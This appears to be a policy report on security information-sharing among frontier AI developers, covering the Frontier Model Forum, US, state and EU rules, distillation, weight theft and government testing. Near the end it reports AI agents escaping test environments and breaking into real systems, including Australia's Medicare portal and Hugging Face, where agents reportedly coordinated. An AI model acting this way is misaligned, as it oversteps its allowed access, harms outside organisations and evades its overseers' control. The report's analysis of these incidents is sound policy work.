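Older industries have at least been able to organise a campaign. In November 2026, 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend the legal protections for sharing cyber threat information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Banks and utilities were among those asking for a renewal through 2035. Trade associations are best at lobbying, but so far their campaign has not changed Senator Rand Paul's position.

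### Did older associations cope better?

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term renewal of the law. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Companies that have exchanged warnings for years can rely on existing contracts and habits, but a company that is just starting has to persuade its lawyers first, and they will ask what happens if the law expires next month.

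That is only Daniel's impression, though, and he leads one of the established groups. C2 ISAC is an exception to the pattern he describes, since its founders announced it while the law was on a short extension. But those founders were phone companies that had already worked together for decades.

An association's source of income seems to matter more than its age when the government withdraws support. The MS-ISAC was more than 20 years old when it lost its federal subsidy and then most of its members. In the same year, the member-funded FS-ISAC, which is only a few years older, took on its new British role. The comparison is rough, because banks have far more money than small towns and the British role doesn't depend on American law.

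Nobody seems to have compared how much information different industries shared before and after these changes. A good comparison would be difficult because the government cut other things at the same time. Daniel said that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it lists. Any of these cuts could cause a fall in sharing, and members of a good association might not notice if its staff filled the gap.

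The law may expire this month. Daniel would like Congress to renew it unchanged for a few years and use the time to update it for AI. He thinks its definitions may already cover much of what companies need to share, but he wants it to mention new threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Until the law is updated, a company that wants to warn its competitors about such an attack has to decide whether the warning counts as a threat indicator.

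## How does the frontier AI industry compare on each characteristic?

Of the industries covered so far, frontier AI most resembles telecommunications. Both industries have a few large competitors and little binding law on network security, and their most dangerous attackers are spies who would rather copy data than damage systems. But AI developers have worked with government for only a few years, while telecommunications companies have done so for decades. AI developers also have more to lose from theft, because a model's weights are the product.

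The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Characteristic | Frontier AI in late 2026 | What other industries suggest will follow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About seven American developers, with Chinese ones months behind | A joint body is easy to set up |
| Similarity | High in technology, lower in size and business | One firm's warnings are useful to the others |
| Existing regulation | Weak on security in the US, stronger in the EU | Firms put off expensive protection |
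| Threat of regulation | Moderate in general, weak for the security of weights | Firms make visible promises |
| Shared threat | Strong, but outsiders bear much of the harm | Firms share warnings more readily than they pay for repairs |
| Rivalry | Intense, and partly about technical secrets | Firms hold back details of break-ins |
| Association | Three years old, small and without power to punish | It helps only where members are already willing |

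### A few developers, with others close behind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest publicly available models. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also train large general-purpose models, so there are about seven American developers in all. All of them except xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body for safety and security.

The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be several months behind the leaders and still qualify.

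Some Chinese developers would probably meet the Forum's capability requirement. The best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. But no Chinese developer is a member. The Forum also requires a record of safety work, and American developers believe they need protection from theft by some Chinese companies.

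The frontier AI industry is concentrated within the United States, but less so among everyone who can build a dangerous model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. Even a perfect American partnership would therefore delay the spread of a new ability by only some months. That delay would still be useful, because a hospital or water utility could use the time to fix flaws that the newest models find.

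The developers operate similarly in the ways that matter for warnings. They train similar kinds of models on large clusters of chips and sell access over the internet, so a trick that works against one company's model may work against another's. Their businesses differ more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have protected huge cloud networks for many years, while OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger and rent a lot of their computing from larger companies. Some of Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon and Google. A cloud company has good reason to care about its tenants' security, much as a clearinghouse cares about its banks, but Amazon and Google also sell models that compete with Anthropic's.

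Companies with closed models worry most about theft of their weights. A developer that gives its weights away doesn't share that threat, though it may still care about attacks on its network.

### Security duties in California, New York and the EU

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. In effect, California enforces standards that companies set for themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would do little to persuade a company to protect its weights properly if doing so cost $100 million a year.

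Large developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a company's best model, the company wouldn't have to report it unless someone got hurt as a result. Financial damage to the developer doesn't count either, because a fall in the value of shares isn't damage to property, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

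New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They also say the final version follows California's law on some key definitions, so the faster deadline may not lead developers to disclose many more thefts.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's law will give the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. The department already examines banks and enforces cybersecurity rules against them, so AI developers will answer to an agency with experience in the industry that people usually hold up as the model for security partnerships. However, the department still has to hire people who understand AI.

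The European Union imposes the strongest duties. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to protect them and their physical infrastructure against attack and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

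A voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to reporting the theft of model weights, normally within five days, even if no one has died. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

European law could matter a great deal to American security, because protecting a model's weights in Europe does little good if a thief can take an identical copy from an American server. But the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and the pollution research suggests that rules work best when someone monitors compliance. Examiners visit banks regularly, but the United States has no equivalent for AI developers yet.

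### The executive order of June 2026

No general US federal law requires developers to protect their weights or report a theft. The main federal policy is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and its framework for developers is voluntary.

The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has officials set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to

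- ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and
- work with officials to choose those partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model for defence early.

Officials had until 1 August to design this framework, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days of access, the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

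The order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with developers and infrastructure companies, whose participation is again voluntary. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify them and help distribute fixes.

Most of the order is about using AI to protect other people's computers. It names the theft of American intellectual property as a concern, but it sets no security standard for the developers' own networks. The only models it mentions protecting are the copies that developers lend to the government. Morgan Lewis advises companies to examine those protections before taking part, including who may use what they share and for what purpose.

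It also leaves developers without an obvious lead agency. The Treasury forms the clearinghouse, the NSA classifies models, and CISA helps utilities and local governments get access to defensive tools. Many developers already had voluntary channels to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A bank knows to call the Treasury or its regulator, but an AI company with an urgent warning has to choose among at least four offices, some of which have dealt with it for only a few months.

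### How credible is the threat of more rules?

Before the order, some officials had publicly discussed an "FDA for AI", by analogy with the agency that approves new drugs. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final text rules this out by stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

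The administration has also tried to limit state rules. A December 2025 order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress passed something similar, developers might have federal duties in place of state ones, and it is not yet clear which would be stricter.

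But the government can act without new rules. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version of it with more safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, by former Pentagon official Hersman (2026), describes the episode. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. The order's promise not to require licences covers only its own framework, so it didn't stop officials from using other powers.

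Some leaders of frontier AI companies are asking for rules that they would have to obey. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

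A company that wants rules won't cooperate just to avoid them, but it may cooperate to shape them, as power companies did when they lent engineers to write the grid's standards. It may also want a minimum standard that binds its competitors, which seems to be partly why the chemical industry's association asked Congress to revive mandatory plant security. Either motive could make a voluntary partnership a way to prepare for regulation instead of a substitute for it.

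Congress is divided on whether the voluntary approach is enough. Democrats called it dangerously insufficient at a House hearing two days after the order, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. So some new rules for frontier AI look fairly likely within a few years. A federal rule on how to protect weights looks less likely, because most current proposals concern what models can do and when companies may release them. The threat of regulation is therefore weakest for weight security, where the phone companies' experience suggests developers most need it.

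### Copying a model from outside

Distillation copies a model through its answers, so it requires a huge number of questions but no break-in. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as an efficient way to pass skills from a large, expensive model to a smaller one.

It is also an ordinary part of AI research. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that developers commonly use it to create training data. People largely accept it when the researchers aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. So a developer can't assume that every customer who asks a lot of questions is stealing.

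That makes pooled information valuable. Suppose a copier needs 10 million answers, and each of four developers investigates any customer who collects more than 3 million. The copier can take 2.5 million from each without triggering an investigation. If the developers compare payment details and internet addresses, they can see that one customer is behind all 10 million. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about Chinese copying through the Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

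Distillation hurts developers directly but slowly. Their service keeps running, but a competitor may soon sell something similar for less. Other people bear the rest of the harm. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director points out that the copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. He expects AI-assisted attacks to be hardest on small organisations with weak defences in water, energy, health care and local government. Small water utilities, few of which belong to the water sector's ISAC, could therefore suffer because an AI developer failed to detect distillation.

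*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that the industry's defences against distillation are necessary but not sufficient. Large-scale distillation takes a lot of computing power, so governments can make it harder by limiting chip exports, which no private partnership can do. The case for government help is fairly strong, but developers sharing information with each other is still just as valuable, because officials can't see who is querying a model.

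### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the whole model rather than an imitation, and can use it as soon as they have suitable chips. Stolen submarine plans, by contrast, are of little use without a shipyard.

How much a developer would lose if its model weights were stolen depends on what the thief did with them. If a spy agency used the model in secret, the company would lose few customers and might never find out. If the thief published the weights, the company could lose a large part of its business. Neither would stop the company's operations, so theft is closer to the Salt Typhoon spying than to a blackout.

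One poorly protected developer can also undo much of the others' work. Suppose four companies have equally good models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year:

| Developers that cut their own risk from 10% to 1% | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Three | 13% |
| All four | 4% |

When three companies are careful and a fourth is not, most of the remaining danger comes from the fourth. The table also overstates how much the three companies' precautions help, since it assumes that a thief who fails at one company doesn't try harder at another. A partnership that leaves out a leading developer therefore loses much of its value to the public, which is a reason to include xAI in the Forum's sharing agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the Forum planned early in 2026 to try sharing with frontier companies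 outside its membership.

Developers may not underinvest in protecting weights as badly as phone companies underinvested in their networks, because weights are very expensive to produce and a company's lead over its rivals depends on them. But models become outdated quickly. If free models are only about three months behind, stealing a model that is already on sale gains the thief perhaps three months. The most valuable targets are unreleased models, and outsiders often don't know they exist.

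### What would a rival learn?

AI developers compete on how they train models, how much computing power they can get and when their next model will come out. They can share a list of suspicious accounts while revealing almost nothing about any of these. But to explain honestly how an intruder reached the weights, a company might have to describe where it trains its models, how it divides the work between data centres and what it was storing there. A competitor could learn from this about the company's computing plans and perhaps about an unannounced product.

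Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the three kinds of information that the Forum's sharing agreement covers: flaws in models, threats from people trying to get at models, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Threats are the easiest to share. Capabilities are probably the hardest, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also reveals its progress. A bank would be similarly reluctant to show competitors its plans for next year.

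AI companies have mixed incentives to share information about flaws in their models. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so each gains from hearing about it. But business customers prefer models that are hard to misuse, so a company may not want to help a rival improve on this.

To deal with this, the agreement limits members to nine kinds of use, all related to safety or security. For example, they may use what they learn to create training data that fixes a known safety gap. The limits make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve sharing, but they would be hard to police, because an engineer who learns a useful training trick from a rival will still know it when working on the next product.

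Sharing also raises antitrust and export-control concerns. Meserole told Congress that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about both areas of law. Export controls may be a bigger problem for AI companies than for banks, because the warning can be about the restricted technology itself. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even a message between Forum members may cross a border.

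### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Members signed the sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the founding. The phone companies took roughly as long to announce C2 ISAC after Salt Typhoon, but the Forum had no such disaster pushing it to act quickly.

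The Forum is small. Its tax return for the year to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces, lists $2 million in membership dues and one employee. It spent about $1 million that year, a fifth of it on lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows that revenue rose to $3 million the next year. Even if the Forum spent all $3 million on salaries of $200,000, it could employ only 15 people.

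Any one of the six members could easily pay for the whole organisation, so funding isn't the constraint. In Olson's terms, the good that members may fail to provide is candour or costly security work.

Each member appoints one director to the board. The directors listed in the annual report mostly work on policy or public affairs, and none is a chief executive or head of security. That is a weakness for a body that might have to persuade companies to rebuild their networks, though it may suit one that publishes advice on managing risk. By contrast, chief executives sit on the electricity industry's council, and the phone companies put their security chiefs on C2 ISAC's board.

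To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Membership* adds that members must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks. The Forum can therefore be selective about whom it admits. But neither its annual report nor its mission statement mentions any power to inspect a member's security or fine a member that neglects it. Members also don't receive anything like INPO's plant scores.

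Like INPO, the Forum doesn't lobby. This may make its findings more believable, but it also means that no single organization speaks for the industry in Washington. In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models while the government was considering a ban on Chinese ones. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the original list. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. So the Forum's members disagree about whether companies should give away model weights, which other companies want help protecting.

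A few days after the letter, more than 30 companies joined a new Open Secure AI Alliance led by Nvidia. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that the same three developers stayed out. Partnerships can work despite competing bodies, since banks also have several. But warnings may travel slowly between companies that sell closed models and those that favour open ones.

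### Where the predictions conflict

Cooperation should be strongest against distillation and outside attackers. Information about these threats is useful to every developer and reveals little about the one sharing it, and distillation costs developers sales. If the Forum's members can't share this information, the usual advantages of having few firms and a common enemy don't help much.

Voluntary cooperation is likely to be weakest at protecting model weights from a capable foreign government. The necessary security measures are expensive and slow down a company's researchers, for example by limiting which employees can access a model. Much of the benefit goes to outsiders, and no American inspector checks whether the company has taken these measures. The Pentagon faced similar spies and eventually stopped relying on voluntary information sharing alone.

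Frontier AI has few developers, so six members can easily see who never contributes, but none of them can expect to report a break-in anonymously, especially if the report mentions its cloud provider. The small number would also make it quick for the leading companies to agree to hold back a dangerous model, but hard for them to defend the agreement under antitrust law.

The threat of regulation encourages developers to show that they are doing something, but it can also discourage them from sharing information. After the events of June, a company that finds a serious jailbreak in its own model has to consider that a warning to its peers might reach an official who can take the model offline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors.

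The electricity industry gives some idea of which effect is stronger. Utilities joined the E-ISAC, but some still hesitated to report incidents promptly. AI developers will probably do the same, attending meetings and sharing news about attackers while saying less about their own failures. Hersman proposes a more regular channel between developers and government, so that they don't have to invent the rules during a crisis. This could help, but only if developers believe their reports won't trigger another sudden order.

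### What the older industries never faced

Banks and power companies had years to agree on standards. The power grid's first binding cybersecurity rules took about five years to go from law to full compliance. Frontier AI changes faster. A new model must outperform year-old models to meet the Forum's definition of the frontier, so a detailed security standard could be out of date before the companies approve it.

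Fast progress isn't always surprising, though. Meserole told Congress that in early 2025, researchers forecast that the top AI score on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos. A partnership could use forecasts like this to prepare for an ability before any model has it. It would do better to agree on goals, as the pipeline regulator did in 2022, than on particular techniques.

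More unusually, a developer's own models can cause the break-in. The Nvidia-led alliance formed after a breach by an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations.

Chemical plants have also poisoned their neighbours, so AI is not the first industry whose own operations can harm outsiders. But unlike a chemical leak, an AI agent can find a weakness in a stranger's network and exploit it, even though nobody told it to attack that network. Agents also work inside the developers, where some have access that would be valuable to a foreign spy. New York's law will require incident reports to state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible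 Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

An ISAC is poorly suited to incidents of this kind because it mainly helps victims warn each other about outsiders. Members can block a criminal's server, but a developer can't simply block software its own staff rely on. And when the intruder is the developer's own agent, warning competitors also means admitting fault, which might lead to a lawsuit. INPO is a better model for this part of the problem because its reviewers look for mistakes by the plant's own operators.

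The government also needs the developers in a way it never needed banks or water utilities. The June order envisages using frontier models to protect rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Developers know that officials who depend on their models for that work may be slower to punish them for poor security.

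## What have AI developers' voluntary security arrangements achieved so far?

AI developers have readily joined voluntary security arrangements, and several have let the US government test their models before release. There is much less evidence that these arrangements have improved security. Most are less than two years old, and the companies and officials involved have published few details.

The arrangements also differ in whom they protect. Some help developers defend themselves against theft, copying and misuse of their models. Others use the models, or tests of them, to protect everyone else. A developer could contribute generously to the second kind while guarding its own model weights badly.

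| Arrangement | Whom it mainly protects | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Developers and the public | 16 companies signed, and some described parts of their security |
| Frontier Model Forum sharing agreement, March 2025 | Developers, and people at risk from misuse | All six members signed, and the Forum reports that they share |
| AI-ISAC, announced July 2025 | AI companies and infrastructure operators | Officials had a draft plan in February 2026 |
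| Federal testing agreements, expanded May 2026 | The public | The government has tested models more than 40 times |
| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Users of ordinary software | It has started to receive reports of flaws |

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They also agreed to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models by storing them securely, giving access only to people who needed it for their jobs, and running a programme to detect insider threats. The government created no way of checking whether the companies did any of this.

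In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

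Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. The study gives the figure as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, a software company that scores zero in the text but full marks in the table. The discrepancy doesn't affect the Forum's six members, whose scores were as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
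| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Weight security | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The six companies averaged 83% on information sharing and 44% on weight security. The information-sharing score overstates how much they shared, because all 16 companies got one of the four points for belonging to a government consortium, and Forum members got another largely for belonging to the Forum.

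The low scores don't necessarily mean weak security, because a company can protect its weights well without explaining how. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish evidence of it, and publishing the details might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company gave public evidence on each of the three weight-security questions, so the others could probably reveal more without harm. That seems right for something as general as whether a company has an insider-threat programme. But the scores measure disclosure, so a company with 0% could be harder to steal weights from than one with 67%. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret, because Meta was giving away the weights of its main model at the time.

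The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar problem, because the companies that joined already differed from those that didn't.

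### What the Forum's members say they have shared

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what it should cover. About a year later, the Forum reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It reported that it had also used the agreement to write guidance and build sets of test questions for handling requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum said all this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer.

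If so, the agreement has reached the third step on the ladder of success, where firms contribute useful information, and perhaps the fourth, where they change their practice. But the Forum published no totals, so firms could be sharing one jailbreak a month or a hundred a day. It also described no case in which a warning stopped an attack.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Describing a jailbreak could help people use it, and naming the company that reported it would discourage future reports. Annual totals would reveal much less. The public knows how many indicators the government's free sharing service handles mainly because an inspector general audits it, and the Forum has no equivalent auditor. Totals alone would be of limited use, though, since one new contributor raised that service's figures tenfold in a year.

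The exchange of information on Chinese copying, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026, should be easier to judge because a company can count the accounts it closed on a rival's tip. The Forum's progress update came too early to include these counts.

### The AI-ISAC is still missing

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. AI companies would use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals or utilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

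On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo on the AI information-sharing center was "working its way through" the government and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' work and to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. There has been no sign of a launch since.

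The finance industry's ISAC opened 17 months after the presidential directive that prompted it, and the AI-ISAC has now had nearly as long to open. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1998 directive encouraged industries to build their own centres, while government officials are designing the AI-ISAC. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether AI companies want to cooperate, and better evidence that the government can be the slow partner, as council leaders complained in 2006.

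Andersen also hoped that a well-designed centre would keep the industry from setting up "a separate, parallel group". The Forum's agreement was already almost a year old when he spoke, and other groups have since made their own plans.

AI developers still have no sector council or obvious lead agency. A report in August urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge, which would give developers access to more federal services (CyberScoop, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026). In October President Trump instead announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

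A month later, CISA had no visible role in the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. That is plausible, since CISA has spent years building relationships with them. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

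### Letting the government test models

Developers' cooperation with government testers is the best documented of these arrangements. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor by the end of 2024. So at least five of the roughly seven American frontier developers have agreed to testing at some point, including xAI, which doesn't belong to the Forum.

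CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can find out what the underlying model can do. This requires some trust, because a model without safeguards would be particularly dangerous if it leaked.

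NIST says the agreements encourage voluntary product improvements, but its announcement gives no examples. At least one improvement came before the new agreements, in 2025, when CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is a change of practice, the fourth step on the ladder, though fixing a flaw in a product is much cheaper than rebuilding a company's network.

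The tests mainly examine what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer could pass all of them and still have model weights that are easy to steal. NIST's announcement doesn't mention inspecting how companies store their weights.

The terms of this cooperation have also become harder to follow. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August, as the June executive order required, but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't judge whether developers are keeping to unpublished terms. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that staff at the centre, which the government has renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It describes concerns about the centre's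 independence. Developers may become more guarded with testers if they think each result will go straight to officials who can take a model offline, as happened to Anthropic in June.

Voluntary access can also end. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models, and it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Weeks earlier, in early August, the institute had shown its value by reporting that models from both companies had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations. A tester that depends on a company's permission may therefore lose access when the public most wants an independent view.

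### Gold Eagle protects everyone else

The White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order called for, on 14 July 2026 to deal with the large number of software flaws that AI models can now find. A company that discovers a flaw in a widely used program can report it through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped develop. Gold Eagle then checks the flaw, ranks it by urgency and coordinates the repair. It is also meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans.

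Coordinating fixes for software flaws can be slow without a central body. In 2021, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a common logging tool, and CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected programs. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the new clearinghouse will use closed frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws.

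The White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle's work as securing the nation's software, networks and critical infrastructure. The project doesn't set out to protect the developers' own networks. A developer's cooperation is therefore evidence that it will lend its technology to a public project, which also shows off the product, but not that it will pay for expensive protection of its weights.

On the ladder, Gold Eagle has formed and begun to receive contributions. The White House said at the launch that reports were already coming in, but didn't say how many. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House didn't name the participating companies and that the national cyber director declined to say which open-source AI developers had joined. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity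 vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the Treasury manages the project, but that the administration hadn't said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, which may be its main limit. Suppose a hospital can install 20 software updates a month, and AI tools reveal 60 new flaws in its systems each month. It will fall 40 fixes further behind every month, however quickly the reports arrive. A good ranking of the flaws would at least help it fix the most dangerous ones first. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations set priorities.

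Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. If banks worry about this after decades of working with the Treasury, AI companies probably will too.

### Did developers report break-ins promptly?

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are another test of cooperation, because a company that has caused harm has to decide whom to tell and how soon. The record on disclosure is mixed, even within one company.

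In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI knew about the incident in June, it was very slow to tell the victim. If it found out only in September, the main failure was in monitoring its own agents, and a faster reporting channel wouldn't have helped much. The 36-hour reporting deadline for American banks likewise starts only once the bank has determined that a serious incident happened.

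News of another attack came out much faster. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The story was public by 23 July, when *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) presented it as a warning to banks that use AI agents. OpenAI also published an account. More details emerged over the following weeks, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had been communicating and working together. Hugging Face may have been better placed than the operators of a government portal to notice the attack and disclose it.

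It is much harder to find out whether developers privately warned their rivals, because nobody has said publicly whether they did. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure test environments and hacked real companies, so an early warning from one developer could have led the others to check their own environments. The Forum's agreement might cover such a warning, since it includes dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to act by itself.

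In August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, said that no widely adopted framework existed for sharing AI failures confidentially. It had a reason to stress the gap because it was promoting a proposal to fill it, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE comes from the Nvidia-led alliance that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that SAFE's draft principles call for confidential reports and "timely notification" of affected organisations, but they don't define "timely".

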